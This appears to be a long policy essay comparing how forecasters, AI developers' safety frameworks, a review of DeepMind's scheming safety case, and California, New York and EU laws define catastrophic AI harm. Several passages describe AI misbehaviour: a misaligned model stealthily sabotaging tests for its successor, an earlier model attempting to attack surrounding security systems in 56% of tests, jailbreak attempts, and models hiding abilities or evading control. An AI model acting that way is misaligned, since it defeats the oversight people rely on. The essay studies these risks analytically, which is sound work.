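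The Fibonacci sequence doesn't justify the boundaries either. Wisakanto and colleagues chose its starting point to get practical numbers, and say that the growing steps reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society. A scale that multiplied by about 70 at every step would also run from 20 to 500 million deaths, but its third level would begin at about 1,400 deaths instead of 700, so a disaster with 1,000 deaths would be one level lower.

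### What a number can and cannot do

Defining catastrophe with numbers lets someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares mostly about the far future agree on whether 800 million people died, even if they disagree about how much it mattered. Numbers also make it possible to score forecasts. If the 2022 forecasters had been asked about "impressive" AI, nobody could have shown that they underestimated AI progress.

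A very high threshold loses much of this second advantage. The Black Death is about the only disaster in recorded history that comes near the tournament's threshold, so forecasters have almost nothing to practise on. If such a disaster did happen, few people would still care how the forecasts scored. A question about 50 deaths is much less important, but we may learn the answer early enough to use it.

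The usual complaint that cut-offs are arbitrary seems a weak objection to forecasting questions, which only have to be clear. A threshold of 800 million deaths is no more meaningful than one of 799 million or 801 million, but forecasters can give the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds, as insurers do for hurricane losses. Someone might estimate a 60% chance that an AI disaster this century will kill more than 50 people, an 8% chance that one will kill more than 10 million and a 2% chance that one will kill more than 800 million. Readers could then use whichever threshold they liked. Arbitrariness is a bigger problem when a single threshold decides what a government prepares for, since planners may ignore disasters that fall just below it.

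A more serious problem is that these definitions ignore recovery. A war that kills 11% of humanity and is followed by twenty years of successful rebuilding meets the 10% threshold, while one that kills 9% and leaves the survivors permanently unable to rebuild does not, although Ord and Greaves would consider the second far worse. Adding more death thresholds wouldn't help, because they wouldn't measure what happens after the deaths.

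Lost freedom is even harder to count because it has no obvious unit. Wisakanto and colleagues describe it in words instead. One of their examples for level 5 involves unprecedented social control and oppression, and one for level 6 is an AI system that "robustly" disempowers humanity. An assessor could use these examples to classify situations C and D, though they don't specify how long the oppression must last. One could also treat some number of people living under a dictatorship as equivalent to one death. But people would disagree about that number for the same reasons they disagree about whether C is a catastrophe, and counting was attractive mainly as a way to avoid such disagreements.

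In a related warning about probabilities, Bostrom and Cirkovic said it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that suit rigorous methods, because this would leave out many of the largest. Considering only the harms that are easy to count seems to create the same problem. A numerical threshold works well as one test among several, provided that nobody treats a failure to reach it as proof that nothing terrible happened.

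### Situations A and B

Situation A, in which attackers use AI to help them kill 60 people, is too small to meet any global definition here unless the two years of repairs are extraordinarily expensive. It would exceed the 50-death threshold in the 2026 survey if "AI-driven" includes attacks that people carry out with AI assistance. Its death toll alone puts it at level 2, "tragic", on the severity scale, and repairs costing more than $7 billion would raise it to level 3. It might also be a "catastrophic incident" under the US Act if it caused severe enough disruption in one area.

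The death toll in Situation B, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, is eighty times what Bostrom and Cirkovic consider clearly large enough to count. The pandemic reaches level 6 and plainly sets back civilisation in the sense of the US Act, but it falls well short of the threshold of a quarter of humanity. If it killed exactly a tenth, it would also just miss the tournament's threshold, which requires more than 10% of people to die.

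Some catastrophes are hard to assign to a single cause. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions about AI and engineered pathogens, and a pathogen engineered with an AI system's help could belong under either. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance. Adding the two figures risks counting a catastrophe caused by an AI-assisted pathogen twice.

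## Severe harm in AI developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers define the outcomes they want to prevent in published documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework describes which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model is capable of something dangerous. Some definitions include numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, but in practice companies base their decisions mostly on tests of what a model can do.

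### The outcomes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts an outcome as "severe harm" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, used the term "catastrophic risk" and set the same economic threshold, but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms separately.

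If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the definition equates one casualty with $100 million in losses. That is ten times the amount per casualty on the six-level severity scale that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed, so a purely financial disaster has to be very large to meet the definition.

The definition doesn't specify a time period or limit the count to a single incident. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot contributes to 300 deaths a year in different countries. After ten years the total is 3,000, but no single event comes near the threshold.

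OpenAI uses five criteria, some of which draw on Meta's framework, to decide which capabilities to track most closely. There must be a plausible path to the harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people would feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

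OpenAI doesn't require irreversibility, because of the word "or". A cyberattack that wiped out $300 billion in a day would qualify even if the economy recovered within a year. A slow harm qualifies only if it can't be remedied. The chatbot example is unclear because each death is immediate and final, but OpenAI could prevent more deaths after the first year by changing the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures match the threshold in California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document allows that the two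 may define catastrophic risk differently.

Situation A, in which attackers kill 60 people with help from AI, therefore counts under one OpenAI framework but probably not under the other. It would reach the higher threshold only if thousands more suffered grave injuries or the repairs were extraordinarily expensive. Situation B, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, easily passes both thresholds. Situation C, the dictatorship that kills few people, might pass neither, although the legal framework lists the use of AI to "undermine democratic processes" among the risks of manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to those risks exploratory and has set no detailed levels for them.

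In a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but gave no number or exact threshold. It said that a risk that would permanently destroy humanity is clearly severe, while a self-driving car crash is not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. DeepMind wrote that society, not the company, should decide the cases in between.

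DeepMind has a point, since a private company has no special authority to decide how much harm the public should tolerate. But it still has to choose which dangers to test for and when to release a model, and each choice implies a threshold. Leaving out the number only makes that threshold harder for others to see. DeepMind's wording does have one advantage over OpenAI's, since it could cover situation C even if nobody died.

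### From a harm to a capability

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it can observe whether the model kills thousands of people. OpenAI therefore starts by describing how AI could lead to severe harm. It identifies what a model would have to be able to do for that harm to occur, and sets a *capability threshold* at that point. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards.

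OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For biological and chemical threats, High means helping a novice with basic technical training to make a known threat, and Critical includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The distinction depends mainly on how novel the threat is, and only loosely on how many people it could kill.

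A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI warns that this could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors" but does not say how large a catastrophe it means.

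In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, still used the 2025 wording of the two conditions and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

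The evidence came from tests of hacking skill. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

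None of these tests measured deaths or economic damage. A compromised browser could lead to thousands of casualties if someone gained access to the model, got past its safeguards, attacked something people depend on, and did great damage before anyone could stop it. Astra might also start such an attack itself. Both concerns are reasonable, but the test results show only that one of the necessary conditions is met.

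OpenAI's casualty threshold seems to have had little influence on its capability threshold. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical conditions almost word for word, and the top biological tier also matches. Yet the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with as few as 51 deaths, while the *Preparedness Framework* is about thousands. If the casualty threshold determined the capability threshold, one would expect a much lower casualty threshold to produce a lower capability threshold. OpenAI could reply that a model with these abilities threatens harm on both scales. But a less capable model might still be able to contribute to 51 deaths, and it would fall below the top tier.

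OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but didn't say what probability of severe harm it would accept. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate doesn't show that the risk fell, because each successful attempt with Astra could do more damage. Besides refusals, OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and restricts access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

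The company also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had tried in 56% of the tests. Astra's behaviour here is encouraging, but as with the refusal figures, nobody has shown how often a model would have to misbehave before severe harm became too likely.

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the model's abilities and safety) places the model above the company's first chemical and biological threshold but below its second.

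Thresholds of this kind can give a warning before anybody is hurt. Situation E, in which AI agents break into another company's systems and do little damage, falls far short of every casualty figure here, but a developer could still treat the break-in as evidence that its model had reached a cyber threshold. These thresholds work much less well for situation D, the gradual and permanent transfer of decisions to AI systems, because testing a model can't show how much a society has come to depend on it.

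### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, shows what happens to an argument about severe harm when the term has no definition. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it was *misaligned*, meaning that it had goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind supported this with two further claims:

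- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because it did poorly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end.

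The safety case gave examples of severe harm, such as "persuasion, self-proliferation, and cyberoffense", but did not define it. These examples are abilities or activities rather than amounts of harm. A safety case for a medical device would normally name the patient injuries it is meant to prevent.

The reviewers built their definition from two sources. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The UK's National Protective Security Authority has a scale on which "severe" means billions of pounds in losses, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The upper limit of 1,000 deaths in the reviewers' threshold seems to be left over from the British scale, since it would exclude deadlier accidents and an appendix gives the figure as more than 100.

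This choice affects whether DeepMind's first claim is true. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers answered with two cases in which people caused enormous losses without hiding anything:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, citing an article whose headline says "up to £2.3bn".
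- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so by their definition it is a counterexample to DeepMind's claim about human employees. Knight Capital's loss is not, because it is less than half the threshold, although the reviewers call both cases "especially clear". Neither case would count under OpenAI's definition, since $2 billion is only 1% of $200 billion. DeepMind could also argue that neither incident significantly harmed humanity. The reviewers' objection is therefore strong if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but much weaker if it starts at hundreds of billions.

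An accident that gets through a company's checks suggests that a deliberate change could too, so both cases are relevant to DeepMind's claim about deliberate sabotage, although DeepMind could also object that they were accidents. A misaligned model might need to avoid suspicion only until its update went out. A plan that took months, such as secretly weakening the tests that developers will use on the model's successor, would require far more stealth, and the largest harms may require such plans.

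The threshold also affects which routes to harm the safety case has to cover. The reviewers describe an engineer who gives a coding assistant too much access, and a bad configuration change then takes down cloud services that payment processors, airlines and hospitals use. This could happen without the assistant acting stealthily or having hidden goals. Such an outage could easily cost $1 billion, so a safety case with a low threshold has to cover ordinary mistakes. If the threshold had been close to extinction, DeepMind would have had better reason to concentrate on a model that schemes against its developers.

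A safety case also needs more evidence when a failure would be worse. According to the review, engineers of systems that could do severe harm often have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the rule used earlier, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. DeepMind had five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and nine of those eleven checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results only weakly supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities in real use.

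The reviewers' definition also has a gap. They list mass surveillance that erodes privacy and democratic norms among the severe harms that Google's products could make possible. But their threshold counts only financial losses, deaths and casualties, so surveillance that caused none of these would not qualify.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had published it only as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, which would be too demanding for a research paper. But the missing definition would be a flaw in either kind of document, because readers need it to know what the tests are supposed to show. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, without which they could not have found these problems.

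### How twelve frameworks define acceptable risk

DeepMind's vagueness is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

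One group of criteria covered how well companies defined their *risk tolerance*, the most risk they are willing to accept, and all twelve scored below 25% on it. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so it is compatible with a promise to keep the annual chance of 2,000 deaths below one in a million or below one in a hundred.

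A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion would score only 54% overall. Its lowest score in the four areas would be 39%, for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. It would score 75% for governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions. Companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, but no industry can give them an estimate of how likely a new AI model is to help somebody start a pandemic.

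The low scores are partly excusable, because a made-up probability could give a false impression of precision, and a company might reasonably prefer to describe a dangerous capability in words. But the assessors argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies some level of acceptable risk, even if the company never states it. When the level is unstated, outsiders can't examine it or notice if the company raises it. Some companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so if every company took slightly more risk each year, all of them could still claim to be no worse than the others.

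The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than how safely they behave, so a careful company that writes little down could score below one that ignores its own excellent framework. The assessors acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgment. Their paper isn't fully independent of the DeepMind review, since Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI worked on both.

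### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

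The disagreement was about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and mentions no other condition. In the column explaining the risk, however, it says that models able to get around its controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to make a threat such as a cyberattack real.

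OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and the company's internal experts agreed that it lacked this ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

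Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

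The wording favours the critics, because the condition about autonomy appears in the explanation and not in the requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, since a model that can't act for long without direction is less likely to escape its controls. But the company could have written the condition into the requirement if it meant the condition to apply.

OpenAI also seems to have been less cautious about autonomy than about other abilities. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months later, that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same rule to GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, the lack of a definitive test would have been a reason to add the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that long-range autonomy was still a research topic with no formal threshold.

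The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Neither side's case depended on how many people the model might harm, so a lower casualty threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* would not have changed the argument. Moving a few words from one column of the framework to the other would have settled it.

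## Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and the laws that copied it

OpenAI's legal framework takes its figures from SB 53, a California law enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. It also bans materially false statements about such risk. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risk. The definition of the term therefore has legal consequences, and it is much narrower than the ordinary meaning in some ways and much wider in others.

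### The definition clause by clause

In the copy of the law that AGORA reproduces, a statutory catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

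- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" means that the definition depends on what could be predicted beforehand. If a model contributes to 60 deaths in a way nobody could have foreseen, there was, strictly speaking, no catastrophic risk under the statute. "Material" presumably excludes very remote dangers, but the statute gives no probability threshold. A developer that estimates a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a 60-death attack has to decide for itself whether that risk is material.

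A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller models are excluded however dangerous they are, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that they may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development", "storage" and "use" of a frontier model, so it applies even to models that the developer has never released, including one that thieves might copy from its servers.

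The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a wider category with no computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models, even though its published framework need not cover that model. The chapter protects such a report only if the employee reasonably believes there is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". A risk that AI agents will steal $2 billion without hurting anyone meets the definition of catastrophic risk, but it is hard to see how it endangers health or safety.

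The harm has to exceed one of these amounts, so exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion in damage is not enough. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would make 51 casualties. Casualties can't be added to property damage, so an attack that killed 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test.

Summaries of the law often omit that it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for senators before their final vote, describes catastrophic risks as events causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Under the law's text, a gas attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also qualify.

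Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count. If AI agents stole $200 million from a bank and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count, which is far below the threshold. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A computer failure that grounded airlines for a day could cost them $2 billion in business without damaging anything they own, and a court would have to decide whether that is a "loss of property".

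### Sixty deaths that count and sixty that don't

The three listed kinds of conduct exclude more than the numerical thresholds do. In situation A, attackers with help from an AI system kill 60 people. If the system gave them expert-level help with a nerve agent, the definition covers the risk of that attack. If they used it to write code for a cyberattack on a hospital and directed the attack themselves, the definition probably doesn't cover the risk, because humans were supervising. If it helped them build an ordinary bomb, the definition doesn't cover the risk unless the system had also escaped its developer's or user's control. The AI system's help could have been equally important in all three cases.

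Accidents are mostly excluded too. Suppose an AI system that directs air traffic makes a mistake and 300 people die. A human controller who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but not of murder or assault, so the definition would cover the crash only if the system had evaded someone's control. The test is also awkward to apply to deliberate harm, because whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind, and the statute gives no method for establishing a model's state of mind.

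However large a harm is, it meets the definition only if it comes about through one of the listed pathways. In situation B, AI makes possible a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. This would qualify if the virus was designed as a weapon. But if scientists made it with a model's help while working on a vaccine, and it leaked from their laboratory, it was arguably never a weapon, so 800 million people could die from a risk that might not have met the definition. The dictatorship in situation C causes too few casualties to qualify, and the gradual handover of decisions in situation D involves no incident. The break-in in situation E appears to involve conduct the definition covers, but it does too little harm.

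One of the statute's exclusions covers information that people can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Without the words "other than a foundation model", two developers could each excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that the other's chatbot gives it too. The exclusion fits the advice of a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. They recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

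How similar the public version has to be is debatable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, contrasts a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens with a model that combines the information and guides the person through making one. If the steps for making a pathogen are scattered across forty scientific papers, the assembled instructions are probably not publicly available in a similar form.

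The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful American airstrike that AI helped to plan, even if the strike killed hundreds of people. It has no such exclusion for foreign governments or for California's own. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which seems only to repeat the main requirement.

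### How the line moved

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes. It also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

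Newsom did not object to either amount in his veto message. He complained that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

| Text | People | Money | Harm added up over | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Varies with the kind of harm | No figure possible |
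| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | $10 million |
| SB 53, committee's July amendments | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | $20 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | About $100 million |

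The threshold fell from 100 people to 50 in the July amendments. The analysis for the 16 July hearing still gives 100 in its summary of the bill, calling it a "high threshold" that captures "only the most dire situations", but the amended text in the same document has 50. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July. The figure was certainly 50 by the 2 September version.

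The committee gave no reason for halving the casualty threshold. In its analysis, it explained at length why the bill's author had agreed to add audits, faster reporting and a revenue threshold for developers. It introduced the full amended text, which contains the new casualty threshold, with a remark about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Halving the threshold is more than a clarification. The drafters may have wanted a stricter bill, since most of the other July changes strengthened it, but nothing in the document confirms this.

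The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September. It uses a threshold of 50 throughout, again without giving a reason, and no longer describes the threshold as high. But the committee did write that the other changes since July, including the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity, narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

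The description of what the model has to do also became narrower. In July it was enough for a model to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered the attack on a hospital that the attackers directed themselves. The July draft also covered crimes committed with "limited human intervention", while the enacted law requires no meaningful human oversight. The enacted law also dropped the general category of serious or violent felonies from the list of crimes. The casualty threshold is lower than it was in early July, which by itself would make the law stricter, but there are now fewer ways to reach it.

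### One incident or a thousand

Legislators also deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" between July and September. If AI agents ran the same fraud on a thousand companies and took $2 million from each, the total loss would be $2 billion. Under the July text, this would have been a single scheme. Under the enacted law, it would probably count as a thousand incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. A single theft of $1.1 billion from one company would meet the threshold, although the total loss would be little more than half as large.

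The statute doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that the whole fraud was a single incident. The argument would be easier to make if the agents had released one piece of malicious software that spread by itself to all thousand companies, and harder if they had approached each company separately over two years.

The rule can, oddly, cover one risk and exclude another with a much larger expected loss. A developer might be certain that its model will contribute to $2 billion of small frauds next year, and also think there is a 1% chance that the model will steal $1.1 billion at once. Only the theft can be a catastrophic risk under the statute, although its expected loss is $11 million, less than a hundredth of the loss from the frauds.

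There is still a good practical reason for the rule. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular AI models. If the law added up every injury that such a model contributed to in any way, the total would probably exceed 50 within a year for every large developer, and the category would no longer distinguish one model from another. The July wording was a reasonable compromise because it would have counted the thousand frauds together but not unrelated accidents.

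### Money and people

Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per person for SB 53, $10 million for the July draft, and roughly $100 million for OpenAI's framework. These ratios don't put a price on a life. All three definitions count serious injuries the same as deaths, so 51 people could meet SB 53's threshold and all survive. The dollar and casualty thresholds are also separate tests, so applying them doesn't require trading one against the other.

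The ratio of dollars to casualties shows how a definition treats financial disasters compared with physical ones. Relative to its casualty threshold, SB 53's financial threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. When the committee halved the casualty threshold and left the financial one unchanged, it doubled the ratio. This made the casualty threshold easier to reach relative to the financial one, though there is no sign that anyone intended this shift.

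Inflation will slowly push the ratio the other way. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will buy about what $740 million bought in 2025, so the financial threshold will become easier to reach while the threshold for people harmed stays the same. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

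### New York's copy

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53. That version used the older term "critical harm" and set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December together with "chapter amendments", changes that a governor and the legislature agree on after a bill has passed. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the resulting definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's.

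The casualty threshold therefore fell from 100 to 50 in New York as well. The required link between the developer and the harm also became looser. According to Gluck, earlier language in the bill would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. Suppose a model's advice raises a terrorist group's chance of making a working chemical weapon from 2% to 10%, and the group succeeds. Under the older wording, the developer could have argued that the harm was not a probable consequence, because the group was likely to fail even with the model's advice. The new wording requires only a material contribution, which the model may have made.

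The two laws still differ in scope. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research. It takes effect in January 2027.

Because New York and California share a definition, companies don't have to assess the same model against two standards. But New York now also has the gaps in California's definition, including the single-incident rule and the missing pathway for accidents. Two of the largest American states now base their standard on a number for which neither of the California committee's analyses gave a reason.

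### Europe's definitions

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold in deaths or euros. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

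The Act uses numbers to help identify which models to cover, but it leaves the amount of harm to judgment. According to the California committee's analyses, it treats models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, as posing systemic risk by default. Regulators can also consider other signs, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

This wording can cover harms that SB 53 can't. A model that helped a government suppress opposition, as in situation C, could damage fundamental rights without injuring anyone, and the steady transfer of decisions in situation D could affect "society as a whole". But the wording sets no numerical threshold, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an effect is "significant".

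The Act has a separate term for events that have already happened. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
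- "serious harm to property or the environment"

One death is enough to meet this definition, whereas California's requires 51 casualties. The comparison is slightly unfair, because this definition is meant to trigger reports, not to identify the worst dangers.

The infrastructure clause covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The "and" excludes trivial but permanent damage, which the Rio Declaration's "or" includes, but read literally it also excludes serious disruption that can be repaired. If an AI failure cut power to a large city for three weeks and engineers then restored it completely, the blackout would not meet this clause, though it might still qualify through the deaths or property damage it caused. Almost any disruption of a power grid can be repaired, so the clause needs a limit on the cost or time of repair to be of much use.

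### Too low or too narrow

Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet California's threshold. One bad train crash can cause that many, and few people would call it a catastrophe on the scale that worries researchers. Bostrom and Cirkovic consider even 10,000 deaths, about 200 times California's threshold, too few for a global catastrophe. A company could therefore truthfully report a catastrophic risk in its model, and readers might think it meant the end of civilisation.

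The usual reply is that a low threshold is reasonable when the law demands little, as with reporting duties. SB 53 doesn't ban any model, and its supporters, in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A low threshold is also useful for prevention, because a model that can help someone kill 51 people with a biological weapon might help them kill thousands, and nobody can predict exactly where an outbreak will stop.

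This defence seems to justify the number but not the word "catastrophic". The law would work just as well with a plainer term, such as "mass-casualty risk", for the part about people. The defence would also fail if a later law copied the definition but attached heavier duties to it, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses a catastrophic risk.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a related complaint in the same document, calling the definition "vague and overreaching" and saying it lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The bill did set two exact thresholds for the size of the harm, but it set no clear one for probability. The group also objected to the phrase "materially likely" and to a $100 million threshold for computing costs. Neither matches the definitions in the September versions of the bill, so the group's letter may have been about an earlier draft.

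The opposite criticism is that the definition is too narrow. The September analysis describes dangers from AI that the definition leaves out, including lost jobs, market concentration, invasions of privacy and the use of AI to suppress dissent. It calls the implications for democracy and human rights "profound". These harms can occur without 51 casualties or damaged property, and most build up through millions of small events.

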